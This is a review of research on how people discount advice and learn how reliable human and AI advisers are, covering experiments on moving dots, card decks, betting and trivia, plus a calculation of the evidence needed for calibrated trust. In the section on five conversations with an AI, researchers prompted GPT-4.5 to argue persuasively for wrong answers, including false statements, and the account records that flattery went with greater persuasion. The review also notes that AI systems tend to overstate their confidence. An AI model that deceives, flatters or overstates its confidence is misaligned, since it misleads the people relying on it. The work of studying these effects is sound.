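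Yaniv proposes that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's reasons, which makes their own opinion seem better supported. People who know more can think of more reasons for their opinion, which would explain why they discount advice more.

The main alternative explanations are that people overrate themselves or feel committed to their first answer. Yaniv finds both less convincing, because participants responded to the quality of the advice and the limits of their own knowledge, and they answered privately without having to justify themselves. Yaniv's first argument is weaker than it looks, since someone who overrates themselves by a constant amount would also give better advice more weight, but still too little.

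Being wary of what others say may also be sensible. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* suggests an evolutionary reason: other people may try to mislead us, while our own minds generally work in our interest. In the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery accepts that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but points out that they also live in a world where being too trusting can do them serious harm.

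Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found that people were less egocentric and more accurate when they suspended their own judgement. This does not show whether people usually overweight their own opinions because they favour their own reasons, overrate their own ability or defend their first answer, since none of these can affect someone without an initial opinion. They also cite a finding that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them, although someone with eight independent advisers, each as good as they are, should give their own opinion a weight of only one ninth.

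It is often hard to say how much discounting is too much. Jaquiery notes in *Context of advice* that even equal weighting is a form of discounting when the advice comes from an expert. To measure the mistake, researchers need to know the best possible answer on each trial.

### Seven artificial advisers

Zonca and colleagues calculated that answer in their 2026 experiments with moving dots. They also tested whether people discount advice because they misjudge how good it is.

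On each trial, a cloud of dots appeared for half a second, some moving together and the rest at random. Participants marked the direction of movement and stated their confidence from 0% to 100%. An answer counted as correct if it was close enough to the true direction, and a random guess would be correct about 11% of the time. Participants then saw the adviser's answer and confidence beside their own, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction.

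The researchers built each adviser from the participant's own earlier performance. One adviser copied the participant's accuracy, average confidence and how closely their confidence tracked their accuracy. Each of the others differed mainly in one of these three respects. The table shows, in percentage points, how far participants' final accuracy fell short of the best achievable.

| Adviser | Difference from the participant | Shortfall, Experiment 1 | Shortfall, Experiment 2 |
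|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | Right 20 points more often | 12 | 10 |
| Informative confidence | Confidence and accuracy correlate at 0.7 | 8 | 6 |
| Alter ego | None | 4 | 4 |
| Less confident | Average confidence 20 points lower | 4 | Not significant |
| More confident | Average confidence 20 points higher | 3, not significant | Not significant |
| Less accurate | Right 20 points less often | 1, not significant | Not significant |
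| Uninformative confidence | Confidence and accuracy do not correlate | 0 | Not significant |

The benchmark is a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities by probabilities. It starts with no information about how accurate the participant or adviser is, how confident they usually are, or how well their confidence tracks accuracy. It learns these from the same feedback the participant sees. On each trial, it combines both answers and both confidence ratings to find the most probable direction. The researchers compared the participant's final answer with that direction.

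The benchmark is demanding because the researchers trained the network in advance on the behavior of 7,680 simulated agents, produced by the same algorithms as the advisers. Participants had no such preparation, so part of their shortfall may have been unavoidable.

In Experiment 1, with 46 participants, average accuracy rose from 42% before advice to 51% after it. The gain was 16 percentage points with the more accurate adviser and 11 with the one whose confidence was informative. No adviser reliably reduced accuracy. The best advisers helped participants most, but participants also wasted their advice most.

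The average weight of advice was 0.36. It should have been about 0.5, since the advisers were on average about as accurate as the participants. Participants favoured their own judgement even though they estimated the advisers' accuracy at 56% and their own at 55%. The true figures were 45% and 46%, so they overrated both about equally.

Participants also adjusted too little for differences in advisers' accuracy. According to the fitted model, they gave an adviser who was 20 points more accurate than themselves about 0.06 more weight than an equally accurate one, while the benchmark difference was about 0.17. Part of the shortfall arose because participants underestimated the more accurate adviser, whom they rated only 10 points above themselves. But the adjustment was too small even for a 10-point difference.

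An adviser whose average confidence was 20 points higher also got about 0.06 more weight. Average confidence therefore influenced participants as much as accuracy did, although it doesn't show who is right. But participants made too little use of the adviser's confidence on particular trials, where it could be informative. They fell short of the benchmark by more than seven times as much in using the adviser's confidence as in using their own.

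Experiment 2 removed most of the uncertainty about the advisers. Before each block, another 43 participants saw their own accuracy and average confidence next to the adviser's, along with a graph of how well each one's confidence had tracked accuracy. They still received feedback on every trial.

The information made little difference. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53%, and the average weight of advice was 0.35. Participants' weights were not detectably closer to the benchmark than in Experiment 1, although participants responded slightly better when the adviser was more confident than they were.

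Zonca and colleagues conclude that people favour their own opinion by default and, separately, fail to apply what they know about an adviser in general to the decision in front of them. For example, someone who has read that an adviser's confidence is highly informative may still keep their own opinion when that adviser is very sure. The researchers explained how to read the graph but not how to use it, so the experiment does not show that training would fail.

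The results make it unlikely that people discount advice because they don't know how accurate the adviser is. Suspicion of the adviser's motives is also a less plausible cause, since participants knew the advisers were artificial, though they could still have been cautious out of habit. Overconfidence plays a small part, as the more overconfident half of participants discounted advice by only about 0.03 more than the rest. The results don't rule out Yaniv's explanation, because reading that an adviser is right 60% of the time is still different from having seen the dots oneself.

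People differed a lot in how well they used advice. The third of participants closest to the benchmark gained 13 points on average, while the third furthest from it gained 0–2 points with most advisers and lost 4 with the less accurate one. Some of that difference is expected, because the benchmark is designed to maximise accuracy. Participants whose own confidence tracked their accuracy well also used advice better, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' skill at the task.

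### When advice changes the value of results

Advice can also affect how people interpret the results they could use to judge it. In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011) gave 21 people one piece of advice before a task of 168 trials. On each trial, participants chose one of four card decks and won or lost points. Two decks had identical good payoffs, and the other two had identical worse ones. Someone who had done the task before, and whose pay depended partly on how well the participant did, had recommended one deck on a paper form.

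Participants chose the recommended deck on 41.5% of trials and another deck with the same payoffs on only 21.5%. This preference lasted for the whole experiment.

Biele and colleagues compared two ways in which advice might have this effect. In the first, it raises the starting expectation for the recommended deck, and ordinary prediction-error learning follows. In the second, it adds a bonus to every payoff from that deck:

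new value = old value + learning rate × (payoff + bonus − old value)

The effects of the head start and the bonus change in opposite directions over time. The table shows how much each would raise a deck's estimated value above what its payoffs alone would produce, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a head start or bonus of 10 points.

| Times the deck has been chosen | Head start of 10 points | Bonus of 10 points per payoff |
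|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

A head start for the recommended deck wears off as results come in, but a bonus is added to each result from that deck, so its effect builds up and lasts. With a bonus of 10 points, a loss of 5 points counts as a gain of 5.

A bonus explains the lasting preference better than a head start does. The bonus model was about 40 times more probable, by the BIC, than a model in which people ignored the advice after the first trial. A model with both a bonus and a head start was about 30 times more probable than that same model, and it was the best model by another common criterion. The evidence for a bonus is therefore stronger than the evidence against a head start. Models in which the bonus grew after good advice and shrank after bad advice generally did no better.

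A learner with a bonus ends up with a permanently wrong estimate, yet in simulations such learners usually earned more than those with a head start, even when half the advice was bad. The bonus helped because the learners' choices were noisy. A learner who knows which deck is best but often picks another will do better if the bonus exaggerates the best deck's lead. The bonus becomes harmful when it is larger than the real difference between decks. If a bad deck yields 8 points less than a good one, a bonus of 10 on the bad deck will keep a learner preferring it however many results they see.

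The brain scans were consistent with a bonus. The septal area and left caudate, two regions deep in the brain, were more active after both wins and losses when participants had followed the advice. But participants chose when to follow it, so those trials may have differed in other ways. The sample was also small.

### Optimism about advisers and expert labels

Participants in Biele and colleagues' experiment were learning about decks, but a similar distortion can affect learning about advisers. In the betting task that Leong and Zaki adapted, people started with expectations that were too high, then discounted results that contradicted their current opinion of an adviser.

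These two biases should have different effects over time. In Leong and Zaki's rule, the discount grows with the distance between the current estimate and 50%. If a learner applies the rule while counting results over a long record, the estimate for an adviser who is right half the time will slowly approach 50%, wherever it started. The estimate for an adviser who is right 75% of the time will settle at about 83%, and for one who is right 25% of the time at about 17%. These figures are derived from the rule, not measured, and the full model also gives recent results more weight. Still, they are close to the 81% and 21% that participants reported for those two advisers. The 58% they reported for the adviser who was right half the time would then be what remained of their initial optimism.

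In a further experiment, Leong and Zaki gave participants well-calibrated expectations at the start, and the optimism disappeared. Ratings from other people increased it. One group learned about the advisers and rated them from one to five stars, and a second group saw the average ratings before doing the task. The first group's ratings were already too generous, and seeing them made the second group even more optimistic.

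People can think too highly of an adviser and still use the advice too little, because overrating an adviser and discounting advice involve different comparisons. Participants in the betting task had to bet before hearing the prediction, so they had no opinion of their own to defend. In the dots task, participants overrated both the adviser and themselves, then favored their own opinions over the adviser's.

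Expert labels also create expectations. Meshi, Biele and colleagues (2012), in *How Expert Advice Influences Decision Making*, asked 29 people in Germany to estimate the rents of New York apartments. Participants believed the advice came from a New York estate agent on some trials and from a novice like themselves on others. The advice was always the apartment's true rent.

Every participant gave more weight, on average, to advice from the supposed experts, and participants also rated that advice as more valuable. This was reasonable, because they never saw the correct rents and the label was their main evidence about quality. The analysis left out trials on which people ignored the advice, so it may not capture the label's full effect. Activity in the ventral striatum was higher when participants learned that an expert would advise them, before they saw any advice, which suggests they already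 expected the advice to be worth more.

Other influences on reliance have less to do with reliability. *Trust is a two way street* reports that people are more willing to follow advisers who have first shown trust in them. Chang (2025), in *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames*, kept an adviser's accuracy at 60% in two experiments, with 38 and 74 participants. The first varied only the wording of the advice, and the second also varied whether participants played to win money or to avoid losing it. People relied more on advice that named the card to choose than on advice that named the card to avoid. Advice on what to avoid takes an extra step to follow, so this difference may partly reflect effort rather than trust. In the fitted model, advice on what to choose had more influence when there was money to win, and advice on what to avoid had more when there was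 money to lose. People's actual choices did not consistently show this pattern.

### What feedback corrects

Feedback corrects starting expectations well, though sometimes slowly. In Biele and colleagues' experiment, the five people who received bad advice chose the good decks less often than the others in the first half (p = 0.039), but in the second half the difference was smaller and no longer significant. In Leong and Zaki's task, participants were still somewhat optimistic after 36 results from each adviser. The earlier experiment with two-star and three-star advisers showed that a label's effect can also outlast a run of results. Meshi and colleagues gave no feedback, so their experiment cannot show how long an expert label would matter.

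People discount advice even when they get feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger's first study showed participants the correct answer after each trial, and Yaniv found similar results in 2004 without giving feedback. People also remain overconfident. Participants in Zonca and colleagues' first experiment saw the right answer after every trial, but their confidence averaged 69% while they were right only 46% of the time. Telling people their own figures in Experiment 2 narrowed the gap to 63% confidence and 47% accuracy.

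Biases in how people process feedback are the hardest for feedback to correct. An outcome bonus changes the value of each result before the learner uses it, so more results cannot remove the bonus. More results also cannot remove the bias Leong and Zaki describe, in which people give less weight to results that contradict their opinion. This bias keeps ratings of good and bad advisers too extreme, however long the record is.

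Following a fixed rule can prevent some of these mistakes. Participants working with the more accurate adviser ended up 6 points less accurate than that adviser in Experiment 1 and 4 points less accurate in Experiment 2. Copying all of that adviser's answers would have recovered about half of the 12-point shortfall in Experiment 1 and 4 of the 10 points in Experiment 2. To recover the rest, participants would have had to recognise the trials on which their own answer was better.

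## How people learn the reliability of AI advisers

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoid even a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which they called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported that people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. Both findings can be true, because people may expect a lot from an algorithm at first and then lose faith in it when it errs.

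Trust in AI advice also depends on the kind of question. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites 2019 research with more than 57,000 participants in which people discounted algorithmic advice on tasks they saw as subjective. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 102 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 imagined situations. The students preferred an AI chatbot for factual questions and a person for social ones. They received no advice in the study, so their answers reflect expectations rather than lessons from experience.

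### What people expect before there is a record

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, measured such expectations in seven experiments. In most of them, participants watched an agent make a series of choices and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it seemed in each. They believed the agent was another person in some blocks and a robot or computer algorithm in others. The same rules generated both agents' behaviour, so any average difference in the ratings had to come from the label.

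| What participants watched | Confidence attributed to the machine | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern, robot with human timing | 54 | 46 |
| Finding a faint pattern, robot with fast, regular timing | 64 | 52 |
| Finding a faint pattern, "computer algorithm" | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing the larger or smaller of two countries by population | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

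In another experiment, participants looked for the pattern themselves and could change their choice after seeing the agent's. When the choices differed, the odds of switching were about four times as high when the agent was an algorithm as when it was a person.

Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute more confidence to machines because they expect them to be more accurate. They showed 57 people one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time, then made both equally accurate. Participants still rated the formerly better one as more confident, by 59 to 55. Beliefs about accuracy can therefore affect how confident an adviser seems, though this gap is less than half the 8–12 points found in the other pattern-finding experiments. The effect also shrank as participants watched the agents, but did not disappear. The researchers registered these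 experiments between December 2022 and September 2024, and people's expectations of AI may well have changed since then.

High expectations also affect what people do with advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants who disagreed with advice presented as ChatGPT's switched to its answer 58% of the time. People usually discount other people's advice much more than this. The advice really came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own, so switching left their accuracy unchanged at 63%. Participants took more of the advice if they thought ChatGPT more intelligent, but not if they thought it more conscious.

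### Five conversations with an AI

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people's trust changes as they get to know an adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The questions were hard enough that people were right only about half the time. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

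In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers assigned it an answer to each question, prompted it to argue for that answer as persuasively as possible, and allowed it to make false statements. They told participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two, and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers counted how often it persuaded the participant.

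| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: one the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: one the participant was sure about, and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: one the participant was sure about, and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

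People who received feedback relied much more on advisers with a good record than on those with a bad one. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. Reliance was 48% for bad advisers and 38% for good ones, but this gap is not significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers.

In the third experiment, an AI that had argued for four wrong answers in a row still talked 48% of participants out of a correct answer to the fifth and final question. Participants had been 95% confident in their initial answer on average. The researchers estimated that people that sure would change their minds by chance only about 3% of the time, compared with about 40% for the unsure participants in the first experiment.

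The 67% also needs careful interpretation, because the adviser in the third experiment was always wrong on the final question. Participants who trusted a helpful adviser's record therefore gave up a correct answer, but this was more bad luck than bad judgement. A learner who starts by treating every level of reliability as equally likely, then sees the adviser get four out of four answers right, would estimate the adviser's reliability at 0.83. The same feedback had just shown participants that two of their own four confident answers were wrong.

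Following the unhelpful adviser is harder to justify. After four errors, the same learner would estimate its reliability at 0.17, so its disagreement would be a reason for participants to keep their own answer. Yet 61% of participants in the first experiment followed it.

### Why the record went unnoticed without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung found that people doing the dots task could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Jones and colleagues did not find this ability. The difference in design between the studies probably explains most of the conflict in their results.

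In the dots task, accurate advisers agreed with participants more often than inaccurate ones did. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had been right on two and wrong on two. A helpful adviser agreed with the two right answers and an unhelpful one with the two wrong answers, so both agreed half the time. Participants were also very sure of all four answers, so weighting agreement by confidence could not help them tell the advisers apart. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have kept participants from learning through agreement.

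These experiments resemble different everyday uses of AI. A programmer who asks an AI about a familiar language is roughly in the position of participants in the dots experiment, and can learn something from whether the AI agrees with them. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness is closer to the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

Participants had one other clue, the quality of the arguments. In the third experiment's first four conversations without feedback, the AI won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Participants evidently noticed that something was wrong with many of the false arguments. But they did not trust the adviser less as a result. On the final question, an unhelpful adviser persuaded them as often as a helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their answer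 but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

This clue is also weakest when people are unsure of their first answer, which is when they most need it. Across all four experiments, arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% sure of that answer, but only about one point with people who were 50% sure.

### Trust that starts high

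The AI won a high share of disagreements from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected participants to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved itself. In the first experiment, a mixed adviser won 77% of disagreements in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. An unhelpful adviser's share fell from 56% to 35%, while a helpful one's rose from 80% to 95%. In the second experiment, where participants got no feedback, no adviser's share clearly changed.

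Ordinary learning can make trust in an AI fall more after errors than it rises after correct answers, just as it can make a good reputation easier to lose than to gain. If someone's starting belief about an AI's accuracy is Beta(8, 2), four correct answers raise the mean from 0.80 to 0.86, but four wrong ones lower it to 0.57. Even after four errors, this person might have reason to follow the AI if they would otherwise be guessing.

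A good record probably earns an AI adviser some extra trust, so the researchers' conclusion that trust in these systems is "lost rather than gained" is slightly too strong. In their fourth experiment, a helpful AI's success rate rose from 83% to 90%, which was not a significant increase. But the AI had argued mostly for right answers in the first conversations and for right answers only half the time in the last. When the researchers compared conversations with the same balance of right and wrong answers, the success rate rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041), though another reasonable comparison gave p = 0.098.

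### What static hints showed

A high success rate in the first conversation could mean that people trust AI or that the AI argues well. To separate these explanations, the third experiment replaced the conversation with a single message for half of the participants. The message, attributed to "the LLM Assistant", named an answer and gave no reasons.

These hints were much less persuasive, changing 17% of answers on the final question, compared with 42% for conversations. The difference was already present on the first question, where participants who received feedback sided with the AI in about 30% of disagreements after hints and 61–74% after conversations. Much of the high initial "trust" was therefore a response to the arguments, and the label alone had less effect, at least on questions where people already felt sure.

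Hints with a good record still did better than hints with a bad one, by 25% to 6% with feedback. A good record multiplied the odds that a hint worked by about five and the odds that a conversation worked by about eight, and these two effects did not differ significantly. People may therefore learn about a talking AI much as they learn about any cue that is sometimes right, with the conversation adding its own persuasive effect. However, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two effects, because each combination of conditions had only 39 to 61 people.

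### AI and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were American adults recruited online, and some of them played the adviser, with the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 50% of the time.

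| Adviser | Final success after a helpful record | Final success after a mixed record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI, but the experiment did not test the effect of believing that an adviser is an AI. The researchers never told participants which kind of adviser they had. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, while about half of those who talked to a person thought they were talking to an AI. This mistake made no detectable difference to how often the human advisers succeeded (51% against 47%).

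The arguments differed a lot more. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Even when the researchers assigned them the right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

That may explain why a good record helped the AI but not the humans. An adviser who names the right answer but gives a nonsensical reason has shown luck rather than expertise. Participants estimated that helpful humans and helpful AIs had made errors about equally often, but rated the AIs as more reliable (5.4 against 4.3 out of 7). They may have been right. The human advisers were arguing about questions they often could not answer, so the result is weak evidence of how people would compare an AI with a human expert.

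In the experiment, a mixed record reduced the AI's persuasiveness more than the humans', as Dietvorst's work on algorithm aversion would suggest, but even then the AI was no less persuasive than they were. In the 2013 betting task, where people and algorithms made predictions without arguing for them, participants treated the two alike overall.

### Knowing that an adviser is bad and following it anyway

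Participants in the first experiment rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded 61% of them. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants noticed that the helpful adviser made fewer errors (they rated its errors at 3.0 out of 7, and those of each other adviser at 4.0), but all three advisers were equally persuasive. Participants' ratings reflected the advisers' quality better than their reliance on the advice did.

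Participants also could not tell why the unhelpful adviser was wrong. When given feedback, they rated honest error and instructions to mislead as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). A record of results alone could not have shown which explanation was right.

The AI's manner also seems to have mattered. Its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when its first message flattered the participant. The researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation, but they did not assign flattery at random, so this is only a correlation. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability were not.

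These experiments were short and artificial. Participants had five brief conversations in one session and earned nothing extra for being right. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and the researchers tested the effect of having no feedback only on these students. The advisers argued for whichever answer the prompt assigned, whereas an ordinary assistant's errors are mostly unintended. An assistant that errs by accident might warn its user by sounding less sure, but it might also sound just as sure.

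### Learning what an AI's confidence means

If an AI's stated confidence were accurate, people could judge how far to trust each answer without a long record of its past answers. But AI systems often claim more confidence than their accuracy justifies. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this overconfidence.

Each of 200 participants did 50 trials. In each trial, they saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI named the colour with the most dots and stated its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and then saw whether it was. In fact, the colours always had equal numbers of dots, so only the stated confidence could help participants judge the AI's answer. The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, which differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy.

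| AI's confidence | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants correct, trials 1–10 | Participants correct, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, participants with an overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. They had learned to correct for the AI's over- or underconfidence.

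Li and Steyvers model the translation with two numbers. Baseline trust, *b*, is a general tendency to think the AI is right. Sensitivity, *w*, is how strongly the person responds to differences in stated confidence:

log-odds of expected accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

Someone with a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1 expects the AI to be right as often as its stated confidence implies. Participants began with a *b* of about 0.6 and a *w* of about 0.7, so they expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when its stated confidence was 50%, and 89% of the time when it was 90%.

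After each result, the learner changes both numbers by the prediction-error rule, with separate learning rates:

new *b* = *b* + learning rate for *b* × prediction error

new *w* = *w* + learning rate for *w* × prediction error × log-odds of stated confidence

If the AI reports 90% confidence and is wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. With the average learning rates for errors in the overconfident condition (0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*), *b* falls from 0.6 to 0.19 and *w* from 0.7 to 0.60. The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, the learner expects it to be right 82% of the time.

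By the end, participants with the overconfident AI expected it to be right about 13% of the time when its stated confidence was 50%, while those with the underconfident AI expected about 92%. Both groups had adjusted in the right direction, since at that confidence level the overconfident AI was almost never right and the underconfident AI almost always was.

The reversed condition was much harder. In it, 44% of participants were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. In the model, their sensitivity ended up close to zero. They had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the advice was right, but had not learned to treat it as a sign that the advice was wrong. Players in the earlier card game with the blindfolded adviser likewise failed to exploit decks that were reliably wrong.

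Li and Steyvers attribute some people's failure to learn how reliable the AI was to low learning rates. When the AI was wrong, people who failed to learn changed their sensitivity at a rate of 0.015, compared with 0.50 for those who succeeded. But the researchers had sorted people by how well they did late in the task, so a difference in fitted learning rates was almost certain. The rates describe the failure in more detail but don't explain why some people failed to learn.

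The results show what people can do under very good conditions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time. Participants also saw every result at once and had no opinion of their own to defend. Zonca and colleagues' participants, who did have their own opinions, made poor use of their advisers' confidence even after seeing a graph of how informative it was.

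### Beliefs that stay put

Learning looked slower when researchers asked people directly what they believed. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI on three tasks, with ten trials of each. The AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

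Before each task, participants also said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. These replies show how firm a belief is. For example, someone who thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and would move to 64% after a right answer or 54% after a wrong one, is reasoning as if they had already seen nine results. The researchers used these replies to calculate how far each later result should have moved the person's belief under Bayes' rule. On average, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

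Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data and found that this average combined two very different kinds of response. Participants did not change their stated belief at all after 67% of results. When they did change it, they moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required. The typical participant therefore did not move halfway each time.

The second figure overstates how well people updated their beliefs, because it leaves out every trial on which they should have changed their stated belief but did not. The first may understate it. If a belief of 60% is as firm as ten earlier results would make it, a right answer on the fifth trial should raise it by less than three points, and someone who thinks in round numbers would leave the slider where it was. Consistent with this, participants were more likely to change their stated belief when the result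 was further from what they had expected.

Rounding doesn't explain every case, though. Some participants never changed their stated belief within any of the three tasks. They saw results about as surprising as the other participants did, and both groups started roughly 30 percentage points from the truth. By the end of each task, those who never changed their belief were still 30 points off on average, while the others were 21 points off.

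Biswas and colleagues use these results to distinguish three failures that an average would combine. A person may not change their belief at all, may change it too little, or may change it but keep relying on the AI as before. The study's data are mainly about the first two, and the researchers did not test the third directly. The best evidence for the third comes from Jones and colleagues, whose participants gave the unhelpful adviser a low rating and then followed its advice.

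In the original experiment, by contrast, Biswas and colleagues found that people who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often. One likely reason for the difference is that their participants decided whether to rely on the AI in general, much as in the betting task. Jones and colleagues' participants decided after hearing a new argument, which could outweigh what they knew about the adviser.

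Differences in measurement also help to explain why people seemed to learn so well in Li and Steyvers' experiment. Participants only had to say "right" or "wrong", so a change in belief from 52% to 48% could turn a wrong judgement into a right one. The same change is easy to miss on a slider. Participants also earned a cent for each correct judgement, and the AI's confidence gave them far more information per trial than a record of successes and failures would.

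### One system, many tasks

People may consult the same chatbot about grammar, travel and pictures in one afternoon, which creates a difficulty that the earlier experiments mostly left out. Biswas and colleagues found that people's beliefs about the AI carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3–4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who rated the AI 30 points higher than another person did after the picture questions would start the grammar task rating it about 9–12 points higher, even though the AI was bad at grammar.

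The researchers treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were using the same system, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others, so some carry-over is reasonable until they see results on the new task. It becomes a mistake if people overestimate how closely the abilities are related or are slow to give up that assumption. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants made both mistakes, expecting an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

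People also judge an AI's reliability by the difficulty of the tasks it fails. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought an AI was less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. This makes sense for human advisers, since someone who gets simple sums wrong will probably get difficult ones wrong too. The inference is less safe for an AI, which may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard.

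## What calibrated trust in AI advisers requires

The experiments on advice suggest that people learn well how reliable an adviser is only under fairly demanding conditions. They need to check enough of the advice, and the adviser has to stay the same while they do. Success on one kind of task has to predict success on the next. The adviser has to agree with people because both are right, not to please them, and has to sound surer when the advice is better. AI advisers in late 2026 fall short on all of these conditions to some degree.

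Nearly all the evidence for this comes from what people chose, predicted or said. None of the AI experiments in this section used brain scans. The scans in Boorman and colleagues' betting task fit the idea that people judge advisers partly by whether the advisers agree with them, but the bets had already shown that. The conclusions about AI advisers would hardly change if every brain result described so far turned out to be wrong.

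### How many checked answers it takes

Suppose a user wants to know whether an AI is right 90% or 80% of the time, and at first thinks the two are equally likely. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Each wrong answer halves them, because a 90% adviser is half as likely to make a mistake as an 80% adviser.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplying into adding. If the AI really is right 90% of the time, the average gain per checked answer is

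expected log-likelihood ratio = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.0367

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.00. Dividing 3.00 by 0.0367 gives about 82 checked answers. The same calculation for other pairs gives these figures:

| True accuracy | Alternative | Checked answers needed, on average | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 33 | 7 |
| 90% | 80% | 82 | 8 |
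| 99% | 98% | 960 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 9,700 | 10 |

In every row, the better adviser makes half as many errors as the worse one, and the user has to see roughly seven to ten errors to tell which is better. Errors become rarer as advisers improve, so personal experience becomes less informative. Someone who checks one answer a day could tell a 90% accurate adviser from an 80% accurate one in under three months, but would need more than two and a half years to tell 99% from 98%.

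These are averages, and individual users' records vary a lot by chance. After 82 answers from an adviser that is right 90% of the time, about 12% of users would have seen enough errors to make 80% accuracy look more likely than 90%.

The calculation also assumes that users check perfectly. If they misjudge one answer in 20 at random, and account for this, the first comparison takes about 117 checks instead of 82. The comparison between 99% and 98% takes about 4,500 because most of the apparent errors are now the user's own mistakes, so users need to check very accurately to measure a very accurate adviser.

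For many purposes, being unable to tell two advisers apart may not matter. It takes about 82 answers to tell an adviser that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, and over those answers the worse one makes about eight more errors. Telling 98% from 99% takes about 960 answers, over which the worse one makes about ten more errors. The number of extra errors is therefore about the same, but with the better pair they are spread over far more answers. The difficulty is serious when a single error can be seriously harmful, as with a drug dose, because that is when people most need to know the error rate and they can't learn it from their own experience.

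All of this describes an ideal learner who sees every result. Real users probably learn more slowly. Biswas and colleagues' participants changed their stated beliefs too little, and many users never see results.

### When a new model takes over

AI companies now often release a new model within weeks of the last one, so someone who has used the same app for a year may have taken advice from several models under one name.

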